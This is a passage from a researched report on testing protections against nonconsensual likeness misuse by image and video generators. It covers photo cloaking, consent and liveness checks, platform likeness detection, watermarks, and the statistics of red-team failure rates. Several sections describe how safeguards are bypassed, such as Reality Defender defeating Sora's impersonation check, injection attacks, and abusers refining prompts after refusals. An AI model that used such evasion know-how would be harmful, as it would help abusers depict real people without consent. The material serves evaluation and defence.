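A useful test would fine-tune a separate copy of the downloadable model on each volunteer's photographs, generate ordinary clothed portraits, and measure how many match photographs kept out of the training. Repeating this with 5, 10 and 20 photographs would show how many an abuser needs. The tester could separately check whether the original model draws nudity by asking it for nude images of invented adults. If the fine-tuned copies draw recognisable volunteers and the original draws convincing nudes, an abuser could probably combine the two, though the tester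 would not have demonstrated it.

### Protecting photographs before posting them

People can also try to make their photographs harder to misuse by altering the pixels slightly before posting, so that the picture looks normal to viewers but an image model extracts the wrong face from it. *No Way To Steal My Face* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, October 2026) describes one such method, called IDGuardian.

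IDGuardian may change each colour value in a photograph by at most 8 on a scale of 255. It adjusts the photograph 200 times. Each adjustment pushes the photograph's embeddings, as computed by the face recogniser FaceNet and the general image model CLIP, away from those of the original. It also pushes an image generator's output away from the person's face. This requires running a generator during the adjustments, and the researchers used IP-Adapter SDXL Plus Face.

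The protection was tested on photographs of 50 people. Seven generators received the original and altered versions, and the new pictures were compared with the originals. The score is the average similarity given by three face recognisers, ArcFace, FaceNet and VGG-Face. The test was repeated after the altered photographs were compressed as JPEG files or blurred.

| Generator | Original photograph | Protected | Protected, then compressed | Protected, then blurred |
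|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | 0.382 | 0.036 | 0.141 | 0.220 |
| IP-Adapter SDXL Plus Face | 0.582 | 0.126 | 0.340 | 0.376 |
| BLIP-Diffusion | 0.336 | 0.220 | 0.215 | 0.247 |
| InfiniteID | 0.675 | 0.444 | 0.384 | 0.412 |
| PhotoMaker | 0.327 | 0.142 | 0.135 | 0.147 |
| DreamBooth | 0.525 | 0.336 | 0.331 | 0.405 |
| InfiniteYou | 0.673 | 0.301 | 0.322 | 0.316 |

Similarity fell for every generator, and nearly always by more than with any of the five rival methods. The protection worked best on the generator the software was optimised against and on that generator's close relative. Compression, which websites often apply to photographs people post, undid much of the protection on those two. The similarity score for IP-Adapter SDXL Plus Face rose from 0.126 to 0.340 with light compression, and to about 0.40 with a stronger setting.

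The protection was weaker from the start on other generators. InfiniteID still scored 0.444 with protected photographs, higher than IP-Adapter, BLIP-Diffusion or PhotoMaker scored with unprotected ones. Xiong and colleagues also tested the protection on four commercial services, where they reported "a certain degree of defense" and showed example pictures.

The measure slightly favours the method, because IDGuardian trains against FaceNet, which then supplies a third of the score. For a version of IDGuardian trained on an older generator, average similarity across the seven generators fell by 56% when measured with FaceNet, 50% with ArcFace and 46% with VGG-Face. The advantage is therefore small, and similarity still fell substantially on the two recognisers that the software had not trained against.

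An average also hides how often a protected photograph still produces a likeness. Reporting the match rate for each recogniser would show this.

These tests also leave out the kind of edit that Grok's users requested. The seven generators draw a new portrait based on the face in the photograph, but an editor that changes only the clothes can leave the original face in place. Hiding the face from recognisers then makes no difference, because viewers can still see it as clearly as before.

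In Xiong and colleagues' tests on more than 50 cases, human raters chose IDGuardian over the other methods 92% of the time, and a GPT model chose it 94% of the time. But both were judging which method hid the person best, and the least recognisable of six pictures can still be recognisable, especially to somebody who knows the person. The raters were also comparing faces from public photo collections, whereas a victim's colleagues know her hair, her build and perhaps the room behind her.

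A stronger test would use volunteers and their friends. The friends would see pictures generated from protected and unprotected photographs of the volunteers, mixed with pictures of similar-looking strangers, and name anyone they recognised. If they named the volunteers in pictures generated from protected photographs no more often than they misidentified strangers, the protection would have hidden the volunteers from the people whose recognition does the most harm.

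## Testing whether the person depicted has consented

Consent verification requires a product to establish that the person depicted agreed before it generates anything, whereas altering a photograph before posting it leaves that person to protect themselves. Some products require confirmation from the person depicted, and others accept the user's claim that the person agreed.

### From a ticked box to an identity check

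The weakest test of consent is a declaration by the user. Venice sells access to Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's video generator. According to Venice's *Seedance face consent*, its programming interface checks uploads for faces. If it finds one, it returns an error and a statement that the likeness is the user's own or that everyone shown has given explicit, legal consent. The user can then generate the video by resending the request with three confirmations set to "true". Venice rejects recognisable public figures and sexual content involving minors whatever the user confirms. The declaration can't stop users who lie, though it may deter careless ones and gives Venice grounds to suspend an account.

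An opt-out, such as the one OpenAI introduced for public figures in 2025, considers the depicted person's wishes, but it treats anyone who hasn't opted out as having consented. People have to know that the product exists and apply to each company separately. Enforcing an opt-out against uploaded photographs also requires searching a gallery of everyone who opted out, which produces some false matches. If 10,000 people opted out, a portrait of somebody unrelated would match about ten of them at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%.

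Enrolment is stronger because the person takes part. To create a Google avatar, an adult account holder records their face and voice and turns their head when prompted, according to Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar*. Users also have to read out a series of numbers, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts*. Only the account holder can make videos with the avatar, so Google does not have to manage permissions for other users.

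An outside identity check links an account to a verified name. Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, said in *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025) that such checks make users more accountable but take away their anonymity. A passport shows who the user is, but not whether someone else in a photograph has consented. The check establishes consent only if the service also matches the verified person to the face in the picture.

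The checks on a model such as Seedance 2.0 can differ by seller. In February 2026, ByteDance stopped accepting realistic photographs of people as references on its Jimeng platform and added live verification for avatars (TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices*, 2026). *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that CapCut, ByteDance's video editor, blocks uploads containing real faces. ComfyUI, a program for building image and video workflows, offers Seedance 2.0 with a liveness check, while Venice requires only the declaration. A test result for Seedance 2.0 is therefore hard to interpret without the seller and the date.

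### Sora's characters

OpenAI's Sora app had one of the most elaborate consent systems of any video generator. When Sora 2 launched in September 2025, the app blocked videos of real people unless the person depicted had enrolled through a feature called cameo, later renamed characters. Enrolment included a face scan and a liveness check. OpenAI's *Characters* lists four settings for who could use a character: only the owner, people the owner approved, mutual followers, or everyone. Owners could add written instructions, such as never to appear in political content. They could also see and delete any video that included their character, even another user's unpublished draft.

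Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, told Ostrovsky that it had beaten the anti-impersonation check within 24 hours. Its researchers used public footage of executives and entertainers and succeeded with every person they tried. OpenAI replied that the researchers had built "a sophisticated deepfake system" and that it was continually strengthening Sora. Reality Defender's chief executive said that any smart 10th grader could find the tools.

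The test shows that the check could fail, but the article does not give the number of people or attempts. Five successes out of five would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%, and twenty out of twenty with one as low as 86%. If the researchers tried several times for each person, the success rate per attempt could be much lower.

*Sora is showing us how broken deepfake detection is* reports that some users who had enrolled their own likenesses found videos of themselves shouting racial slurs or appearing in fetish content. The enrolment check may have worked correctly in these cases, since the users had given other people permission to use their faces.

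OpenAI later added a second route, described in *Creating with Sora safely* (March 2026), which let users upload photographs of family and friends after attesting that everyone shown had consented. The company applied stricter content filters to these videos than to characters. Those filters might have stopped a sexual video, but not an innocent-looking one made without consent. People who had not enrolled had previously been protected by a block, but now depended on the uploader telling the truth. OpenAI withdrew Sora on 26 April 2026.

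### Five stages to test

An enrolment system has several parts that can fail separately. The table lists what a tester should measure at each stage and whether error rates are available.

| Stage | What to measure | Published error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness check | Fakes accepted and genuine people rejected | For separate liveness software; none for Sora, Google avatars or Seedance |
| Match between the live face and the pictures | False matches and misses | For recognisers in general; none for these products |
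| Stored permission | Settings saved wrongly or attached to the wrong person | None |
| Enforcement at each generation | Forbidden uses allowed and permitted uses blocked | None |
| Withdrawal | Time until new videos stop, and what happens to old ones | None |

OpenAI's safety table for Sora 2 covers the content filters but not the consent check. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), for the model behind Google's avatars in the Gemini app, describes red-teaming and other safety testing but gives no error rates for likenesses or enrolment.

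Seedance shows why the face match needs its own test. ComfyUI's *Seedance 2.0 Real Human* explains that the user uploads a portrait, opens a link and completes a liveness check. ByteDance then issues an ID for the verified person and compares the faces in later uploads with the original verification. The guide describes this comparison only for later uploads, so it is unclear whether ByteDance also compares the first portrait with the live face. A tester could find out by uploading one volunteer's portrait and having another volunteer complete the liveness check.

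Enforcement tests should include group photographs. If one person in a picture has enrolled and the other hasn't, a system that stops after finding one match will animate both.

### Measuring the liveness check

The international standard for testing liveness checks, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers presentation attacks, in which somebody shows the camera a fake such as a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. It defines two error rates:

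APCER = attacks accepted as genuine / all attacks

BPCER = genuine presentations rejected as attacks / all genuine presentations

APCER is the attack presentation classification error rate, and BPCER is the bona fide presentation classification error rate. As in face matching, the operator chooses a cut-off score, and a stricter cut-off lowers APCER but raises BPCER.

Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers for NIST in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*. They used about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations, mostly still pictures. They counted any picture an algorithm failed to process as a detected attack, so these failures lower the share of attacks missed (APCER) and raise the share of genuine presentations flagged as attacks (BPCER).

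The next table gives their results for attempts to impersonate someone. The middle columns show APCER when the software rejects 1% of genuine pictures. NIST did not disclose what the numbered attacks were.

| Attack | APCER, best algorithm | APCER, tenth best | Lowest BPCER with APCER held to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph or screen, edges usually visible | 0% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| The same, zoomed in to hide the edges | 0.5% | 6% | 0.6% |
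| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 6% | 0.03% |
| Type 7 | 1.2% | 42% | 1.2% |
| Type 1 | 7% | 47% | 6.9% |
| Type 4 | 13% | 59% | 20% |

The best algorithm differs from row to row, so the table makes any single product look better than it is. One algorithm from ID R&D caught every ordinary photograph and screen attack but missed 42% of type 4 attacks and 42% of type 7 attacks. An attacker can choose whichever type works, so the worst row matters more than an average. The zero miss rate for silicone masks is also uncertain because there were only 207 mask pictures, and a true miss rate of up to about 1.4% could plausibly have produced no misses.

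Combining the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms detected every kind of impersonation better than the best single algorithm did. Many algorithms also did better on video than on stills, although the test included only 79 impersonation videos. Ngan and colleagues compared rejections of genuine people across races and sexes and found no group that consistently fared worse across algorithms.

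These results do not apply directly to the enrolment systems in image products. The algorithms date from early 2023 and examined recorded pictures without any interaction. NIST did not test active checks, such as Google's prompts to turn the head or read out numbers. It also did not test injection attacks, in which an attacker feeds a fake video into the software in place of the camera's picture.

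Injection attacks may now be a greater danger than presentation attacks. In Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*, Allgrove of the testing laboratory Ingenium says that defences against presentation attacks are "fairly mature" and that injection is the industry's main fear in 2026. According to iProov (2026), which sells liveness checks, injection has its own testing specification, CEN/TS 18099. Good results under ISO/IEC 30107-3, which covers presentation attacks, therefore do not establish that a product can stop injected video.

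### How the errors combine

Someone who wants to misuse a face can choose which route to take, but must get past every stage on it. The rates below are invented. They describe a hypothetical product that offers enrolment and also accepts other photographs if the user says the person depicted has consented.

| Attempt | Passes the liveness check | Passes the face match | Gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
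| Genuine user enrols | 97% | 95% | 92% |
| Attacker shows the camera a fake of the victim | 5% | 95% | 4.8% |
| Attacker shows their own face, then uploads the victim's photograph | 97% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Victim's identical twin does the same | 97% | 90% | 87% |
| Attacker uploads the photograph and ticks the box | No check | No check | 100% |

Multiplying the rates in each row gives the last column, provided the match rate applies to people who passed the liveness check. The face match adds almost no protection against an attacker with a fake, because a good fake is made to match the depicted person's face.

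Retries would raise the success rate of the attacker with a fake to about 22% over five independent attempts. But real attempts aren't independent, since a poor fake may fail every time and a persistent attacker may learn from each failure. Testers should therefore report success per person after a stated number of attempts, as well as success per attempt.

A perfect liveness check would reduce the second row to zero but leave the last row at 100%, because abusers would upload photographs instead. Google's avatars show the limits of enrolment. Google's *Gemini Omni* describes them as "completely optional", tells users that they can continue uploading their own photos, and mentions no check that an uploaded face belongs to the user. An avatar therefore restricts who can use it but doesn't stop others from uploading a picture of the same person.

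A real person's likeness can also get past the consent check if the system takes it for an invented face. ComfyUI's *Unlock Seedance 2.0 real human video generation* explains that AI-generated portraits of people who don't exist need no verification, and that ByteDance's server decides whether a picture is one of these. But an AI-generated portrait can also depict a real person. *OpenAI adds reusable ‘characters’ and video stitching to Sora* raised the same problem in 2025, noting that OpenAI had not explained how Sora would tell invented people from real ones. A tester could generate portraits of consenting volunteers and measure how often the system accepts them without verification.

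Enforcement errors accumulate even when enrolment is sound. If a product wrongly allows 0.5% of forbidden uses, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### What a matching face does not establish

Face matching can show that the person who enrolled is probably the person in the picture, but not that they understood what they were agreeing to or that nobody pressured them. For example, a woman can pass a liveness check while her partner stands behind the phone telling her what to do.

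The permission setting also doesn't record which uses the person had in mind. Scientific American suggests that Jake Paul gained attention by letting people make videos with his likeness on Sora. A teacher might have chosen the same setting expecting jokes from her friends, and Sora would have stored the same permission for both. The EU's ban on nonconsensual intimate images requires explicit consent to the particular use, so a general setting of "everyone" would probably not make a sexual video lawful.

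Sora's written instructions could narrow the permission, but a model had to decide whether each request complied with them. Asking the person to approve every video before its release would be more reliable, but tiresome for anyone with many followers. The product would also still have to make sure that the right person approved.

A signed contract can define a use much more precisely. Commenting under ComfyUI's announcement, a visual-effects producer objected that an actor's written consent should be enough, and that calling the actor back for every new angle or costume was impractical. ByteDance's system partly addresses the second complaint. According to APIYI's *Asset library*, a reseller's guide, the actor can complete the check on their own phone, and the account holder can then upload more pictures of the same actor without another check. But that single check can then authorise pictures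 the actor has never seen. Keeping the contract alongside the live check would let a human reviewer compare a disputed video with the agreed terms.

People can also withdraw consent, and products differ greatly in what happens then. On Sora, people could revoke access to their likeness and delete other users' videos of them. At Google, deleting the recordings used to create an avatar prevents new videos with it but leaves published ones online. Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar on YouTube* adds that other people's remixes also remain, unless the owner separately opts the video out of remixing. Venice lets account holders revoke the consent they declared, but its guide describes no such control for the person depicted. After a revocation, the same user can upload the photograph and tick the consent box again.

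### Twins, lookalikes and the dead

Identical twins have nearly the same face but may want different rules for its use. If one enrols and the other refuses, a strict match threshold might block the twin who agreed, while a loose one might let that twin authorise pictures of the other. Lookalikes pose a milder version of this problem, and a fixed threshold will expose some groups to it more than others because false match rates differ between groups. NIST has tested recognisers on twins separately, and a consent test should do the same instead of relying on a false match rate for random strangers. Even perfect recognition would not fully solve the problem, because friends may still mistake a picture of one twin for the other.

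A dead person cannot pass a liveness check. Another commenter under ComfyUI's announcement wanted to use a photograph of their grandmother and asked whether showing their own face to the webcam would authorise it. If she has died, the system can only refuse or make an exception. An exception for relatives or estates would require someone to check documents and settle family disputes. An exception for historical figures would be easier to run, but it would allow videos like those Sora made of Martin Luther King Jr., and his family might object.

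### Collecting faces in order to protect them

The visual-effects producer also doubted that actors would let a company they had no relationship with store their facial data. Someone whose facial data is stolen can't change their face the way they could change a password. Google keeps the recordings in the user's account until the user deletes them or has not used them for three years, and human reviewers may help with safety checks that use the recordings. Google promises not to sell the recordings or use them to identify anyone. It does not offer Gemini avatars in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, according to its *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps*.

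The defence that enrolment is voluntary and that people can delete their data is fair for people who want to appear in videos, but weaker for people who only want to stay out of them. Google accepts complaints about likenesses made without consent only from adults with a personal account, in regions where its selfie verification is available. A victim may therefore have to give Google a picture of her face before she can complain.

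The default rule largely determines who has to provide face data. Under an opt-out that covers uploaded photographs, the company needs face data from the people who least want to be involved. If the product instead refuses every real face that hasn't enrolled, only people who want to appear need to provide data, and no one else has to do anything. But the product then also refuses the photograph of the grandmother, and any other picture whose subject would have agreed but can't or won't sit for a scan.

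## Measuring the detection of likenesses after publication

A consent check covers only the product that runs it. Someone can make a fake with another tool and post it on YouTube or Facebook, and the person shown may not hear about it for weeks. Some platforms try to shorten that delay with likeness detection, which searches new uploads or advertisements for the faces of people who have enrolled.

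### How YouTube's search works

YouTube tested its system with a few well-known creators in 2025. According to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026), the company opened it that October to creators in its Partner Program, who earn money from their videos. Some politicians and journalists gained access in March 2026, and all creators aged 18 or over in May. YouTube still calls the tool experimental and does not offer it in every country.

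To enrol, the owner or manager of a channel submits a government identity document and a short selfie video. YouTube builds a template of the person's face from the selfie and from videos they have already posted. Its software then searches each new upload once for the enrolled faces and lists possible matches for each person to review. For each video, they can request removal on privacy grounds, file a copyright complaint if it reuses their own footage, or archive the match, which leaves the video online.

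YouTube grants a removal request only if the video shows a realistic altered or synthetic version of the person, and it may still leave parody and satire online.

The search also has gaps that better face matching would not close. Children and people without a role on a channel can't enrol, and YouTube does not scan videos posted before a person enrolled. People can still complain about a video that the search doesn't cover, but they have to find it themselves.

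### Why a face match is not enough

YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* describes the tool as looking for people's likenesses in AI-generated content. But YouTube warns on its help page that the results may include genuine footage, such as clips from a creator's videos reposted by other channels. Good fakes and genuine clips both resemble the person, so they can't be distinguished by matching faces alone. Someone still has to decide whether the video is AI-generated or altered, and whether the person or the platform's rules permit it.

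YouTube first leaves these decisions to the enrolled person, who is well placed to make them. A doctor, for example, knows whether she ever recommended a particular pill on camera and whether she let anyone make a video of her doing so.

The person who posted the video may disagree. Since August 2026, a likeness claim has been able to block a video completely, and the uploader can dispute it. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, lists the grounds:

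- the person does not appear in the video
- the video is not altered or made with AI
- the person gave explicit consent
- the video is parody, satire or in the public interest

YouTube did not disclose in its announcement how many disputes succeed. Counts of successful disputes on each ground would help show whether the mistakes come from face matching, judging what is AI-generated or judging what is permitted. They would still miss some errors, because not every uploader with a good case will file a dispute.

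Some fakes keep the genuine face and change only the voice, for example by adding cloned speech to a real interview. Macdonald (2026) reports in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* that YouTube added voice to its likeness detection in September. Diab (2026) says in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that in December YouTube began offering a search for imitations of artists' singing voices.

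### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well such a search works:

precision = fakes found / all videos flagged

recall = fakes found / all fakes uploaded

Suppose YouTube searches 10 million uploads for one enrolled person, and each upload shows one face. Five of the uploads are fakes of that person, and the software finds 90% of them, or 4.5 on average. At a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, it also flags about 10 videos of strangers. Precision is 4.5 / 14.5, or about 31%.

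If the FMR is ten times as high for the person's demographic group, a gap within the range that NIST has measured, the software flags about 100 strangers and precision falls to about 4%. Recall stays at 90%, but the person has to review about 105 videos instead of 15 to find the same fakes.

Precision falls further when the software also matches genuine footage of the person. The table includes a case where other channels post 40 genuine clips and the software matches 90% of those too.

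| FMR | Genuine clips posted | Strangers flagged | Genuine clips flagged | Fakes found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 4.5 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 40 | 10 | 36 | 4.5 | 8.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40 | 100 | 36 | 4.5 | 3.2% |

For a popular creator, reposted clips could therefore be a bigger nuisance than false matches. The example also assumes one face per video, which keeps the number of false matches low. With 20 different faces in each upload, the first row would have about 200 false matches and a precision of 2.2%.

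The platform could raise the threshold to shorten the list. NIST notes that operators of face searches sometimes choose a threshold to limit how many candidates go to human reviewers. If a higher threshold cut the false matches in the second row from 100 to 10 but lowered recall to 60%, precision would rise to 23% and two of the five fakes would be left off the list.

Low precision is tolerable when a reviewer can dismiss a false match in a few seconds. It is much more serious when people act on matches without checking them. NIST cites the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system produced thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission. A careless likeness claim can get an innocent person's video taken down, much as a false match in a shop can get an innocent customer thrown out.

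Software that detects AI-generated video could remove many of the real videos from the list. Suppose such a detector is applied to the table's third row and recognises 90% of fakes but wrongly flags 5% of real videos. It would keep about 4 fakes and 2.3 of the 46 real videos, which raises precision from 8.9% to 64% but lowers recall from 90% to 81%. This assumes that all the videos of strangers are real. If some are AI-generated, the detector will correctly flag them, and they will stay on the list as false matches.

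### Meta's search for celebrity scams

Meta uses face matching against "celeb bait", advertisements that use a public figure's picture to lure people to scam websites. Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams* (2024) describes a different order of steps from YouTube's, in which software first checks an advertisement's text, image or video for signs of a scam. If it finds any, and the advertisement seems to show a public figure at risk of this abuse, the software compares the face with that person's profile pictures. Meta blocks the advertisement if the face matches and Meta concludes that it is a scam.

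This avoids the question of whether the image is AI-generated, because a genuine photograph of an actor in a fraudulent advertisement breaks Meta's rules too. It also requires far fewer face comparisons. Suppose 10 million advertisements include five scams that use one actor's face, and the first check flags 100,000 advertisements as suspicious, including 70% of those five. With the same face-matching error rates as in the first row of the table, the software finds on average 3.15 scams and 0.1 false matches. Precision is about 97%, compared with 31% when every item is searched, but recall falls from 90% to 63% because the software never compares the actor's face in scams that the first check misses, however recognisable it is.

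Enrolment is easier on Meta's platforms than on YouTube because Meta uses photographs already on people's profiles. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams* explains that the company converts these photographs into face embeddings, which it regenerates every 12 months. At first, Meta enrolled public figures and let them opt out, but those in the EU and the United Kingdom have to opt in. Engadget's *Meta sues advertisers in Brazil and China over 'celeb bait' scams* reports that more than 500,000 people are enrolled, but this figure doesn't measure how many scams the system catches.

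Meta has published two results that come closer to measuring performance. In the first, face recognition more than doubled the volume of celeb-bait advertisements that the company detected and removed in testing. If the earlier system faced the same advertisements, it must have caught fewer than half of them. But Meta's statement is consistent with recall rising from 10% to 21% or from 45% to 95%.

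User reports of these scams, as a share of all advertisement views, fell by 22% in the first half of 2025. This may be because fewer people saw the scams, or because the remaining ones were harder to recognise. Meta had also introduced other measures, so face matching may not explain the whole fall.

The number of reports also depends on how easy it is to report a scam. In December 2026, the European Commission criticised Meta for not giving users adequate tools to report scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If the Commission is right, the fall in reports is weaker evidence that the scams became rarer.

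The Commission found that millions of scam advertisements had received billions of views in the EU, and that Meta had not properly assessed tactics such as AI-generated images of public figures. Meta rejects the findings and says it took down 159 million advertisements in the last year, according to the Oman Observer's *Meta ordered to protect users From AI scams on Instagram, Facebook* (2026).

Both statements could be true. If Meta had removed 159 million scam advertisements and missed 5 million, its recall would be 97%, yet the ones it missed could have received billions of views. The real figures can't be combined this way because they may cover different places, periods and kinds of scam. A better measure would be the share of all views of scam advertisements that happened before Meta removed them.

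Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content, has also criticised how the company handles deepfakes. MediaPost's *Meta Must Do More To Protect Users From Deepfakes, Oversight Board Says* (2026) reports that the Board did so in two rulings in September, with particular concern about the harassment of women and refugees. Individual cases like these show that Meta's protections can fail, but not how often.

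### What watermarks and provenance records add

A watermark or provenance record can help establish whether an image came from an AI tool. OpenAI uses both for pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.5. The record follows the C2PA standard, and the watermark is Google DeepMind's SynthID. A screenshot discards the record, but the watermark is part of the picture and may survive. OpenAI acknowledges that there is "no single solution to provenance".

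Neither mark identifies the person in the picture or shows that they consented. A mark also doesn't prove that the likeness is fake, because someone may have used ChatGPT only to change the background of a genuine portrait. Rijo reports that under Google's rules, labeling a video as AI-generated doesn't entitle anyone to use another person's likeness.

Fakes also lack a watermark when the tool that made them does not add one, as is the case with many models that people run on their own computers. Suppose 40% of fakes come from tools that add a watermark, and the watermark remains readable in 90% of those. Then only 36% of all fakes have a readable watermark. If a platform acted only on face matches with a readable watermark, its recall would fall from 90% to about 32%.

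The absence of a watermark would be very weak evidence that a flagged video is genuine. In the table's third row, 8.9% of the flagged videos are fakes. If none of the genuine ones has a watermark, about 5.9% of the flagged videos without a watermark are still fakes. A platform that treated unmarked videos as genuine would miss most of the fakes that its face search had found.

### Estimating how many fakes the search misses

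Precision is fairly easy to measure, because people can check the flagged videos. Recall is much harder, since nobody knows how many fakes the search missed. YouTube tells creators on its help page that an empty list is normal and means only that the search has found no unauthorised use of their face. A creator with an empty list can't tell whether there are no fakes or the software has missed them all.

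YouTube's public statements don't settle this either. In March 2026 the company said creators had flagged relatively few videos for removal, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). Amjad Hanif, a YouTube vice president, said most of what creators found was "fairly benign or additive to their overall business". eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* reports that the company called the number of removals "very small".

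Those statements could be true because the search is excellent and there are very few harmful fakes, but also because the search is poor, creators don't check their lists, or, in the case of removals, YouTube rejects many requests. Removal requests can't be used to calculate precision either, because a creator may leave a fake online if it is funny or brings in new viewers.

Checking a random sample of uploads would be impractical. If 5 uploads in 10 million are fakes of a given person, a sample of a million would contain an average of 0.5 fakes of that person.

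Testers can instead recruit volunteers who enrol in the system, make AI videos of them, post the videos from unconnected accounts and count how many reach the volunteers' review lists. The share that appears is an estimate of recall. The test should include fakes from several generators and volunteers from several demographic groups, since miss rates may differ between groups. Testers could also post genuine clips of the volunteers and AI videos of strangers to see whether the search flags those too.

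The result depends on which fakes the testers choose. Suppose they plant 100 videos with a large face looking at the camera and 100 with a small or turned face, and the search finds 95 of the first kind and 55 of the second. Recall is then 75%. If four in five of the fakes that abusers post show a large face looking at the camera, the better estimate is 87%. Testers should therefore publish results for each kind of fake, so that readers can recalculate overall recall when abusers change their methods.

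Planted videos should be harmless, such as one of a volunteer appearing to read a weather forecast. The testers should get the platform's permission and delete the videos afterwards. YouTube could run the test files through its search internally without publishing them, which would also let its engineers see how close each missed fake came to the threshold.

Researchers can also estimate recall by comparing two separate searches. If they find 20 fakes by hand and the detection tool had already flagged 12 of them, the tool's estimated recall is 60%. The estimate will be too high if both searches tend to find the same obvious fakes. YouTube already asks creators to report fakes that its tool missed, but it can't estimate recall from those reports alone because they leave out the fakes the tool found.

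Finding a fake is only the first step in removing it. If the search finds 90% of harmful fakes, people request the removal of 80% of those, and the platform grants 75% of the requests, 54% of the harmful fakes come down. A harmless planted video can't test the platform's handling of requests to remove harmful fakes, because the platform may be right to leave the harmless video online.

In the audit of X by Qiwei and colleagues, copyright complaints worked far better than reports of nonconsensual sexual images. YouTube's review list also offers both privacy and copyright complaints, so the company could publish how often each type succeeds and how long it takes. Copyright complaints help only people who own the footage, and the victim of a wholly invented video usually doesn't own it.

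## What a set of test results can prove about reliability

People who read test results usually want to know whether a product protects a certain kind of person from a certain misuse. They might ask, for example, whether it stops users from making fake photographs of local politicians taking bribes. Suppose a tester makes 300 requests for such pictures and the product delivers none. That supports the claim only if several other things are true:

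- The model can draw the people in the test, and they resemble local politicians in fame, ancestry, sex and age.
- An abuser has no easier route, such as uploading a photograph instead of typing a name.
- The prompts resemble what abusers type, including what they type after a refusal.
- The judge would have noticed a forbidden picture.
- The test included enough people and attempts to rule out a failure rate that matters.
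- The product still fulfils permitted requests.
- The public is using the version that the tester used.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes how well a model does on a fixed set of test items from how well it would do on the wider population of similar items. Claims about protection are nearly always about the wider population. If a product delivers 5 forbidden pictures for 300 prompts, it failed on 1.7% of those prompts, but its failure rate on all similar prompts is less certain because another 300 would probably give a different number. NIST found that two language models can differ significantly on a fixed set without differing significantly on the wider population.

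### Retries and persistent users

An abuser needs only one success, so the failure rate per attempt understates the risk from somebody who keeps trying. If the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − failure rate)ⁿ

where n is the number of attempts. In OpenAI's September test, 1.64% of prompts got a forbidden picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0. At that rate, the chance of at least one forbidden picture is about 15% in 10 attempts, 56% in 50 and 96% in 200.

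The 56% applies to someone who tries 50 different prompts picked at random from a large set like OpenAI's. A real abuser usually wants one particular picture and repeats the same request. Their chance of getting it then depends on how the failures are spread across prompts. In all three cases below, the average failure rate per attempt is 1.64%.

| How failures are spread | Average chance of a failure in 50 attempts at one prompt |
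|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 1.64% of the time | 56% |
| Half the prompts fail 3.28% of the time and half never fail | 41% |
| 1.64% of prompts always fail and the rest never do | 1.64% |

Repeating each prompt several times would show which case is closest. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents. The researchers ran every task five times because an ordinary accuracy score can't distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably. A developer can fix a few prompts that always fail much more easily than failures that could occur on any prompt.

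Abusers also learn from refusals, which raises their chances. Somebody who finds a wording that works one time in ten has a 99.5% chance of at least one success in 50 further attempts, and can share the wording with others. But OpenAI suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern of biological misuse, and a similar rule for likenesses would stop many abusers early. The true chance for a persistent user could therefore be well above or well below 56%.

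A fixed set of prompts misses most of the ways attackers adapt. A better test would assign each red-teamer a consenting volunteer, a type of image to try to produce and a limit of 50 attempts. If the red-teamers succeed against 12 of 40 volunteers, the product fails to protect an estimated 30% of people against 50 attempts by testers of that skill. This estimate doesn't require assuming that the attempts are independent.

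Results from adversarial prompts have the opposite problem when readers apply them to ordinary use. OpenAI warns that its rates are "not representative of how often such prompts arise in production traffic". Suppose one request in a thousand resembles those prompts and the rest never produce a forbidden picture. The failure rate across all requests is then 0.00164%, or about 16 in a million. OpenAI's tools make about 4 billion pictures a week, and at that rate 4 billion requests would produce about 66,000 forbidden pictures. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and only OpenAI can measure the real share of harmful requests.

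### When a test finds no failures

A product that fails on average in 1% of attempts has a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of having no failures in 300 attempts. Testers usually report the failure rate at which that chance is exactly 5%, which is called the 95% upper bound. For 300 attempts with no failures, the upper bound is 0.99%.

When nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect, medical researchers use the rule of three to estimate how common it could still be. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the upper bound on the rate as 3 divided by the number of participants, for trials with more than 30 people. If an image model blocks all 300 attempts to misuse people's likenesses, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

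A perfect result in 300 attempts can't rule out a serious risk from persistent users, because it only puts an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. At that rate, somebody who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of getting a forbidden picture.

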